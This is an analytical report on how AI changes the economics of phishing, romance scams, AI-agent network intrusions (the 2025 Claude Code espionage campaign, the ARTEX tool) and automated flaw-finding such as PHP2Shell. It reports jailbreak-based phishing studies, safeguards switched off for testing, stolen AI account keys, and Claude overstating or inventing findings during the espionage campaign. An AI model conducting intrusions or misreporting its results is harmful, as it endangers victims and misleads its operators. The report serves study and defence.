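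A much larger field trial found a smaller effect. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested phishing emails on about 7,700 people, starting with only their email addresses. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, 4.1 per cent of recipients clicked on generic emails written by hand and 3.7 per cent on generic emails written by AI. Automated tailoring raised the rate to 10.0 per cent. Emails tailored by hand, which the team tried on only 100 people, had a click rate of 24.2 per cent.

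AI tailoring worked 2.4 times as well as an ordinary phishing email, compared with more than four times in 2024. It did less than half as well as people did. The 2024 volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made tailoring easier, and they were expecting emails that matched their interests. Personal detail is also only part of what makes a message believable. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of how people judge such messages, lists other factors, including the apparent sender and the fit with workplace norms.

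For a fraudster, though, the number of people AI can reach easily makes up for the lower quality of its emails. A person who spends 34 minutes on each email would need about 57 hours to write to 100 people, and would get 24 clicks. Writing to 7,700 people this way would take more than two years of full-time work. AI could write to all 7,700 for about $310, at four cents an email, and a 10 per cent click rate would bring 770 clicks. These sums combine costs from one trial with click rates from another, but the gap is too wide for the details to matter much. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the field trial, describes the emails as costing next to nothing.

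Older people are a common target of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. They sent each person one to three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked. That is one click for every 22 emails, close to the rate for generic emails in the university trial. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Nobody received an email written by a person, so the trial shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people, but not that it fools more of them than human-written phishing does.

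### Romance scams

Romance-investment scams take far more conversation than phishing. Scammers befriend people online, build trust over weeks or months, and steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where human trafficking victims type the messages under threat of violence.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them former low-level workers, and five scam victims. They also mapped the roles of the roughly 300 staff in one division in Myanmar. Of these, 87 per cent made first contact with victims or built their trust, almost entirely by text. The other 13 per cent managed the operation, got victims to hand over their money, laundered it and ran the technology.

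The 87 per cent is a share of one division's staff, not of all hours worked in the industry, but it gives a rough idea of what automation could do. If machines took over all the chatting and everybody else worked as before, output per remaining person could rise at most 7.7-fold (1 ÷ 0.13). The real limit may be higher, because managers spend some of their time supervising the people who chat.

All 34 syndicate insiders whom the researchers interviewed about AI, from late 2024 onwards, said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish their messages and draft replies. Only a minority described trials in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once, and nobody reported a scam that ran without people.

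Insiders said that the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Carlini's estimate that AI was far cheaper than human labour rests on the assumption that attackers pay for skilled workers. Carlini also hoped that workers might refuse a repugnant job, but trafficked workers are in no position to refuse. Forced labour had already made long conversations cheap, so AI could save less money than the 87 per cent figure suggests.

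AI may still increase the harm in other ways. Workers could now write fluently to victims in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and so reach more people. Police also cannot raid software the way they raid compounds. Because building trust takes so long, workers dropped people who had little money or seldom answered. If conversations became cheaper, the break-even value would fall and the syndicates would have reason to keep some of these people. Gressel and colleagues expected the cost of using models to keep falling, so the insiders' comparison may not hold for long.

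Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the chatting in a trial in which 22 people texted two partners for seven days. Participants believed that both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants and the human partners 18 per cent. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages.

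The gap in compliance is about six people, and the comparison was not quite even because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and they lacked the experience and desperation of real scammers. Participants also had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the trial did not test whether either could hold a target's interest through the first few messages, when many real targets lose it. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Even so, an AI that only matched these human partners would be good enough for work that syndicates now give to inexperienced people working from a script.

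### Whether writing was the bottleneck

All of these trials measure how well a message or a conversation works. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued that this may be the wrong thing to measure for phishing. If the work of writing emails had been limiting phishing, attacks should have risen sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in phishing reports between 2022 and 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses cut phishing so much when a free writing tool had not visibly increased it, phishing was probably limited more by access to addresses than by the work of writing emails.

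Heiding and colleagues used FBI figures to present phishing as a fast-growing problem, with reports rising from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. Nearly all of that growth came before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda are probably right about mass phishing. One text can serve millions of recipients, so writing it was never a noticeable cost. But in Heiding and colleagues' figures for tailored phishing, web addresses cost about a cent per email, while researching and writing each email by hand took half an hour. That labor was clearly the larger cost, and AI removes nearly all of it.

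Counts of attacks are also a poor way to detect that change. A fraudster who switches from generic emails to tailored ones may deceive more people without sending more emails. And 2023 was early to look for it, because models still needed human help to match experts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves suggested that criminals might be adopting the technology slowly, in which case the increase would come later.

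They also cited Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Better writing doesn't help these scammers, who put off sceptical people mainly because answering them takes time. If an AI could handle the replies for a few cents, some of these scammers might do better with a believable email.

Even a convincing message has to get past filters, and AI helps defenders too. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms would be rare, and an email service that wrongly blocked even 1 per cent of legitimate mail would soon lose its users. Conversations may be harder to filter than emails. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial filters on simulated scams. One flagged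 98 per cent of the tax scams, but none correctly flagged any of the 250 romance scams, which mostly looked like friendly chat.

### Getting the money out

A fraudster who has deceived somebody still has to collect the money and hide where it came from. Herley's paper on targeted attackers explains why this can limit the total stolen. Thieves with stolen bank logins often depend on money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. If mules are scarce, stealing more logins mostly makes each login worth less. Herley saw evidence in 2010 that phishers were already collecting more logins than anybody could use. Under those conditions, doubling the number of successful phishing emails would come nowhere near doubling the money stolen.

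According to the MIT lecture notes *The economics of spam*, spammers typically worked on commission and kept 30 to 50 per cent of the money they brought in. The affiliate programmes they advertised for dealt with the banks and did most of the other back-end work. Getting the customer's attention, the part a language model could improve, earned at most half of the revenue.

Banks can also stop a fraud after the deception has worked. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the trial by Heiding and Lermen had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

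People still handle the last stage of romance scams, too. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that once workers have won a victim's trust, they pass the victim on to senior specialists, because a mistake then would waste weeks of work. The insiders considered this stage, along with running the fake investment platforms and laundering the money, too important to automate. A syndicate that automated the chatting might end up with more victims ready for this stage than its specialists could handle. It would then have to train more specialists, give each victim less attention or let AI do some of the specialists' work.

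Laundering seems to limit message fraud less than it limits theft using stolen bank logins. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. A system that already handles so much could probably handle much more, although nobody has published a measurement of its spare capacity.

### Reported losses

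Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite. There were more than 147,000 victims, so the average loss was about $33,000. Reports of impersonation scams with high losses more than quadrupled in this age group between 2020 and 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

Neither figure shows how much of the damage AI caused. The quadrupling began at least two years before ChatGPT existed, and the totals do not separate frauds that used AI from frauds that did not. Most victims could not say whether AI was used. In the romance-scam trial, some participants briefly suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 could say which.

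The official totals also depend on who reports a loss, and automation could change that. Cheaper attempts mainly add victims who lose small amounts, as in the hypothetical fraud described earlier, and someone who has lost $50 has much less reason to contact the FBI than someone who has lost $33,000. AI could therefore add many such victims without changing the official totals much.

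## Break-ins carried out by AI agents

Breaking into a company's network usually takes more skill than deceiving one of its employees. Once inside, the intruder still has to find out what the network contains, reach the machines that matter and decide which data are worth taking. Software has helped with single steps for decades, but until recently people had to choose the steps and interpret the results. AI agents can now do much of that too.

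### The cost of an attack by hand

A real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts many hours, days or weeks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A skilled team can therefore work on only a few networks at a time. In the ransomware baseline by Murray and colleagues, for example, a group makes about four attempts a week.

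To measure how far an AI agent gets without help, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps, ending in control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. AISI later built a harder network, Zero Energy. The results show how quickly the models improved:

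| Model | Simulated network | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could be luck. However, AISI also found that the later version of Mythos Preview could finish a second simulated network that the first version had failed to finish.

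An attempt costs very little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latter two being Chinese models. If an expert charged $100 an hour (an invented rate), 20 hours of work would cost $2,000. This comparison overstates the models' cost advantage, because none of the three could finish the attack. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model released seven months earlier.

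By December 2026 that objection was much weaker. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A complete attack on this harder network therefore cost less than an unfinished attack by Opus 4.6 on the easier one.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. The agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. Zero Energy partly addresses these weaknesses in the test. It has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models found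 their own routes in every completed run, but an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results, but users can often remove the safeguards from open models. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. If that gap holds, criminals could have an open model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps.

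### The espionage campaign of 2025

Spies were using an AI model against real organisations well before any model could finish AISI's test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at "a handful" of them.

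Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. At its busiest it made several requests a second, which no person could do. A few months earlier, in a case Anthropic reported that summer, people still directed the AI throughout.

People kept control of the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further, and decided which data to take. In one of two examples Anthropic gives, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, which involved copying a database, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes.

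If people still do 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the bottleneck rule means each person's output can grow to at most five to ten times what it was. At that limit, a team that could handle three to six networks by hand could take on 30.

The two examples seem to allow for much more, since an operator who needs ten minutes for every four hours of machine time could in principle supervise 24 tasks at once. But the examples leave out some of the human work, such as choosing targets and building the system that ran the agents. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, and the estimate omits their work too.

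It is also unclear what the 80 to 90 per cent is a share of. Anthropic based the figure on the speed, number and pattern of the requests that the AI received. An agent that tries a thousand things where an expert would try ten makes many requests without saving a hundred times as much labour. Applying the rule requires the share of the original human work that people still have to do, and nobody has measured that for this campaign. I would treat five to ten times as a rough guide to the possible gain, not as a measurement of what the group achieved.

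Claude's mistakes added to the human share of the work, because the operators had to check everything it claimed. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. If people did 10 per cent of the original work and checking added another 5 per cent, the limit would fall from ten times to less than seven. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The results on Zero Energy suggest that they have since become less of an obstacle, at least for the best models.

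It is harder to say how much harm the AI added. A well-funded state group would have spied on somebody anyway, and its staff could arguably have managed a handful of successful break-ins by hand. The AI may mostly have saved the group labour. Even so, the campaign fits badly with the estimate in the model by Murray and colleagues that the most capable spies would launch fewer attacks with the AI of late 2025, unless this group is less capable than that. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available security software, and wrote its own code to connect that software to the AI.

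### The ARTEX attacks

A year later, attackers no longer had to do that programming. In August 2026 a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. The user sets the goal, and AI agents running on almost any language model do most of the work. In October the developer said criminals were abusing the tool and denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer eventually withdrew it, but by then other people had copies and a commercial version was in circulation.

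*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes the FBI's first alert, of 13 November. The FBI said that criminals and states were using ARTEX against government agencies and many critical industries. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (an administrator's level of control) in under three hours, though the alert did not include an average time. Human experts might spread the same work over days.

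Reported victims included banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, where the attacks became national scandals. Microsoft said Chinese state-backed attackers had also used ARTEX against ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage their computers. One break-in at such a supplier can expose many of its customers.

The FBI's second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came out on 5 December. It uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, and the attacks it describes were carried out by agents like those in the first alert. The notice dates the campaigns to October 2026 at the latest. It treats ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, so withdrawing one tool would not have ended the campaigns.

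The attackers did not need the best models. The FBI mostly found Chinese models on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and the attackers favoured them partly for their low cost. Cheap models did poorly on AISI's simulated network, but an agent in that test had to defeat the one network it was given, whereas a criminal can give up on a difficult network and try another. If an attempt costs $1.19 and works once in 1,000 tries, the attacker profits on average when a success brings in more than $1,190. At $2,000 an attempt and the same success rate, a success would have to bring in more than $2 million.

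Some attackers did not pay for the AI they used. Amazon's security team found groups that stole the digital keys to other people's AI accounts and used those accounts to search for more keys. The price of AI hardly matters to a group that steals its access, whereas the romance-scam syndicates told Gressel and colleagues that access cost them more than trafficked workers did.

### Consoles, targets and victims

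The security company Censys found the control pages of more than 1,600 ARTEX installations open to the public internet. This is the most widely quoted measure of ARTEX's spread, but the true number of installations is probably much higher, because a careful user would keep the control page behind a firewall.

The number of consoles does not measure the number of attacks, however. A console's owner may be a security firm testing a client, a researcher studying the tool, or somebody who installed it out of curiosity and never used it. A criminal group may run several consoles and use each against one organisation or hundreds. If, for example, a tenth of the 1,600 consoles belonged to criminals and each was used against ten organisations, the total would be 1,600 attacked organisations. If half belonged to criminals and each was used against 100, the total would be 80,000.

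Counts of targets measure harm more closely but still overstate it. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found activity against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. That is nearly seven times as many targets as in the 2025 espionage campaign. Most of the targets in that campaign escaped, though, and CrowdStrike's count does not show how many of these organisations did.

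### Old weaknesses and more attacks

The clearest evidence on feasibility and scale is an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers. The NCSC published it on 24 November 2026 in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by its chief technology officer for architecture, an incident handler and a data scientist.

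Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. But the agency also said that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and that the agents' tools did not let a typical attacker do anything new. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime, while others left the intruders with access they could use later.

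This is very close to the four-step argument. The attacks were already feasible, and the NCSC attributed the change to the agents' speed, persistence and lower cost. The agents also searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC had judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

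The same post credited the new tools with "an uplift in capability". This is consistent with the rest of the post if the NCSC meant that each attacker could get more done, but not do anything that was previously impossible. The FBI went further and said that ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets. Those people could not feasibly have carried out such attacks before. Both agencies can be right, because the NCSC was writing about typical attackers and the FBI about novices. GCHQ took a middle position in an interview with BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, saying that AI may let more people attempt attacks but that human ability still matters.

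The NCSC's explanation also shows that the victims had already been vulnerable, but no attacker had had the time to look. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, made the same point about weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", in a speech covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

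If attackers are working through a backlog of old weaknesses, the first wave of AI break-ins may be larger than what follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 organisations have an open weakness. Each year attackers working by hand exploit 5 per cent of these weaknesses, which the victims then repair. Owners close another 20 per cent for other reasons, and 100 new ones appear. That makes 20 break-ins a year, and the backlog stays at 400. Now suppose that AI lets attackers exploit 80 per cent a year. In the first year there are 320 break-ins, 16 times as many as before. Owners close the other 80 weaknesses, so only the 100 new ones are left, and break-ins settle at 80 a year, four times the original number.

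Owners who hear about the attacks may also fix weaknesses sooner. The NCSC said that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen, but the same advice was available before September, and the victims had not followed it.

### Noisy attacks and overloaded responders

The attacks also set off alarms, because the agents try everything. The NCSC therefore considers the current tools easy to detect, although it warned that future ones might be built for stealth. The FBI agreed that the agents set off alarms but added that, like the Slammer worm, they move too quickly for defenders to keep up. Its December notice therefore advises organisations to automate the first steps of containment, such as disconnecting an affected machine, and to have staff review them afterwards.

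Cleaning up after a break-in still takes specialists, and by late October they were running short. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that the Israeli company Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October, when a client in Asia called about a breach. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, reports that Greg Davison took calls one weekend from companies under attack and found that the response firms he contacted for help were full. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, notes that some in the industry disagreed with the reports that firms were struggling to keep up.

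The size of the increase cannot be judged from full order books, because a firm that normally uses 90 per cent of its capacity has to turn clients away once demand rises by more than about 11 per cent. Some of the extra work may not involve break-ins. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, Sabin (2026) found defenders struggling with newly discovered flaws and false alarms as well as attacks.

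A shortage of responders can add to the harm. A victim who has to wait for help may be offline for longer, and the intruder has more time inside the network. The number of attacks then affects the damage each one does, whereas the model by Murray and colleagues treats the two as independent. McKenna and Hartzog call this kind of effect "scale is different". The thousandth break-in of the month can do more damage than the first because nobody is free to deal with it.

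Attackers seem to have faced a similar shortage. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that some hackers were launching so many AI-based attacks that they were too busy to collect the ransoms. If so, their income is now limited by how many ransoms they can collect rather than how many systems they can break into, and it will grow more slowly than their number of victims. The victims have to repair their systems whether or not anyone collects a ransom.

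### What incident reports leave open

The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but that doesn't necessarily mean that total attacks rose. If a gang that used to break into 50 companies a year by hand starts using ARTEX and breaks into the same number, AI-assisted attacks go up by 50 and the harm stays the same. An incident report describes what happened to the victim, but it can't show whether the same gang, or another one, would have broken in without AI.

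Investigators also have to infer whether an attacker used AI, and they can be wrong either way. They look for signs such as speed, but ordinary automated tools are fast too, and a person who uses AI slowly and carefully may leave no trace of it. As more investigators learn to look for AI, they will find more of it even if attackers don't use it more often.

Each organisation also sees only some of the attacks. Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, the NCSC relies heavily on victims' reports, and response firms know about the people who call them. Most failed attempts go uncounted, so nobody can calculate a success rate for attacks by AI agents and compare it with the rate for attacks by hand. Security companies also have a commercial interest in reporting a surge, which is a reason to treat their accounts with caution but not to dismiss them.

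The official accounts changed within a month. In early November, Martin wrote that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise that had begun in September. The two statements are compatible, since Martin was writing about new flaws and the NCSC about old weaknesses. But reports of attacks also arrive late, so figures for the autumn of 2026 will probably keep changing.

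The timing suggests that automation increased the total. ARTEX appeared in August, the rise recorded by the NCSC began in September, and responders were fully booked by the end of October. If gangs had merely switched tools, responders would not have run out of capacity unless the new attacks took longer to clean up. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a similar jump in phishing after the release of ChatGPT and did not find one. However, other things changed during the same months, including the number of known flaws, and there is no group of attackers without AI for comparison.

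The FBI said that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less security attention than others, such as old services and websites built for suppliers. Human attackers with limited time would have been more likely to skip these systems, so break-ins there are less likely to have happened anyway. Measuring the increase would require counting all break-ins before and after August 2026, whether or not they involved AI, and sorting them by the kind of system attacked. Insurers may be in the best position to do this, since they pay for the damage whatever tool the attacker used.

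## Finding flaws in software

The AI agents that alarmed the NCSC exploited known weaknesses. Finding a new flaw in a program is a different task, and both attackers and defenders do it. An attacker who finds one still needs an exploit (a working way to use the flaw) and has to use it before people install a fix.

### Software that nobody examined

Before language models, experts found flaws by reading code and running automatic testing tools. Fuzzers, the best-known of these tools, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something crashes. They made the search faster, but a person still had to work out whether a crash mattered.

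Expert time was scarce even for widely used products. In 2024, PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, had its first outside security audit in years. The security firm Quarkslab spent two months on it. According to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, a limited budget restricted the work to the most critical components.

Less popular software got almost no attention. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explained why with a simple formula:

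value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Much of the cost of finding flaws in a program is fixed, because an attacker has to understand the program first, however many users it has. Popular programs are harder to attack because people have tested them more. But attacking a program with 10 million users does not cost 1,000 times as much as attacking one with 10,000, so criminals mostly chose the popular ones. Carlini and colleagues thought that even if the up-front cost were only $1,000, an attacker would need several thousand potential victims to expect any profit. This is the same break-even argument as before, except that the minimum is on the number of victims instead of the gain from each.

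Honest researchers have also neglected little-used programs, partly because attackers did. Large projects may pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a serious flaw, whereas small ones often have nobody to report it to. Little-used programs therefore probably contain many flaws that are easy to find. A person's time was too expensive to spend searching them, but if AI makes the search worthwhile, attackers will find flaws that nobody has looked for.

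### What a cheap search found in 2025

Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, reported 54 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them.

They also had models search the kinds of data that an intruder might find on a victim's computer. Much of it came from the energy company Enron, whose emails and recorded calls became public after its collapse. Some of the results were:

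| What the models searched | Cost of running them | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 browser extensions | $270 | 3 serious flaws and 16 lesser ones |
| Half a million emails, for passwords | $60 to $100 | More than 600 passwords |
| The same emails, for personal secrets | Several thousand dollars | One extramarital affair |
| 680 audio recordings | Up to $15 | 3 discussions that incriminated the company |
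| 1 million images from the web | About $10,000 | 12 images with sensitive financial information |

The researchers concluded that the extension search was still too expensive for attackers, since even companies with millions of users pay an average of only $501 for a flaw of this type. But the cost of running the model, $90 per serious flaw or $270 for all three, was not the main obstacle. The three flaws affected fewer than 3,000 users in total, so an attacker who could reach nearly all of them would need to make only about 9 cents from each to recover that cost.

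But the model could not build exploits, so the researchers had to check all 54 reports by hand. If each check took an hour and an hour cost $100 (both invented figures), checking would add $5,400, and the attacker would need about $1.89 from every user. A model that could check its own findings would have removed this bottleneck, but a cheaper model would hardly have helped.

The searches for secrets and financial information could make individual victims more profitable. Ransomware gangs use the same threat on everyone, locking their files, because everyone wants their files back. Reading each victim's files to find out what they would pay most to protect has rarely been worth a criminal's time. A model can do that reading, but several thousand dollars is a lot to spend on one secret. The image search cost more than $800 per useful image, and the researchers judged it uneconomic too.

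The password search came closer to paying for itself. A conventional tool searched the same emails for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but almost a third of its results were wrong. The best model found twice as many, and fewer than one in 20 of its results were wrong. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model's extra cost was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents, although they warned that people email passwords much less often now than in Enron's time. The model also worked about equally well in every language they tried, while the conventional tool found very few passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin.

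All of these prices are out of date. When the study came out, GPT-4o mini was more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and better at finding passwords. Another hundredfold fall in price would cut the cost of searching a whole company's emails for secrets to tens of dollars.

### Mythos Preview and the step after discovery

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, software makers could use the model to fix their products while attackers had no access to it.

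That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

A large improvement in models' ability to exploit software flaws matters even if they get no better at finding them. It automates the work that Carlini and colleagues had to do by hand, and it can turn known flaws that people had dismissed as harmless into dangerous ones. Defenders also benefit because they can learn which reported flaws to fix first. But restricting access to the models gives defenders only a short head start if open models stay only months behind the best closed ones.

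### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP had a flaw that people had noticed but did not know how to exploit. One of PHP's developers saw the first signs of it in 2024, while fixing a problem that Quarkslab had reported. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody could demonstrate an attack, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the small security team repeatedly stopped and restarted work on the flaw. The foundation, a nonprofit that funds PHP's development, calls the delay a structural failure.

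The security firm Calif began auditing PHP with the help of AI on 30 July 2026. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported that an outsider could use a flaw to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. On 24 August, the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it. Twelve days is short compared with the two-month audit of 2024, but Calif may not deserve all the credit. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif named another researcher as the original discoverer.

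Preparing and releasing the fix took another 71 days, about six times as long as the audit took to find the flaw. The release on 21 October also fixed a related flaw, and the pair became known as PHP2Shell. The biggest web hosting companies had received the fix early so they could protect their customers before attackers learned the details.

That secrecy broke down shortly before the release. Rumours spread online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The foundation also accused Chainguard, a software company with early access to the fix, of releasing it before other PHP users could install it. Attackers could then study the fix to learn about the flaw. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

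The number of attempts was a very poor guide to the number of victims. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Dozens of experts said that most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

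Reports of victims appeared within days. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 28 October that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed attacks using both flaws. The security company GreyNoise counted at least six successful attacks. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a more careful campaign found by another company, Dream. The attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them down to 240 and broke into 24. In 22 of these, the attacker only left a way to return. The attacker concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

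A tenth of the carefully chosen targets were compromised, while millions of mostly untargeted attempts achieved very little. Each attempt took little effort, but each product needed its own version of the exploit, and this tailoring was probably the bottleneck. Dream found signs that the attacker had used Claude Code and two Chinese models, but did not establish how much of the tailoring the AI did. If AI can do most of it, attacks on the next flaw of this kind could have many more victims.

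*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 30 October that more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected. Attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not broken into any site that used WordPress, the popular website software.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes the limited damage to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws and to weeks of secrecy, which lasted long enough to protect the biggest hosting companies. But Amazon saw attempted attacks on 17 October, four days before the public fix, so at least one attacker had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

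The October fix was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, including one it had only partly fixed in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). By December the industry was debating whether it had overreacted, which *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses. The small number of known victims doesn't show whether it had, because the emergency measures may have kept that number small. But the measures also did some harm, since people lost access to websites and, in Japan, to banks that had gone offline.

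### When defenders automate too

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that automated flaw-finding had so far helped defenders more than attackers. Developers can run the same tools as attackers on their own code and remove flaws before releasing it, so an attacker who runs the tools later will find fewer. The PHP case partly supports this argument, because researchers working for the defence reported the flaw ten weeks before the public learned of it.

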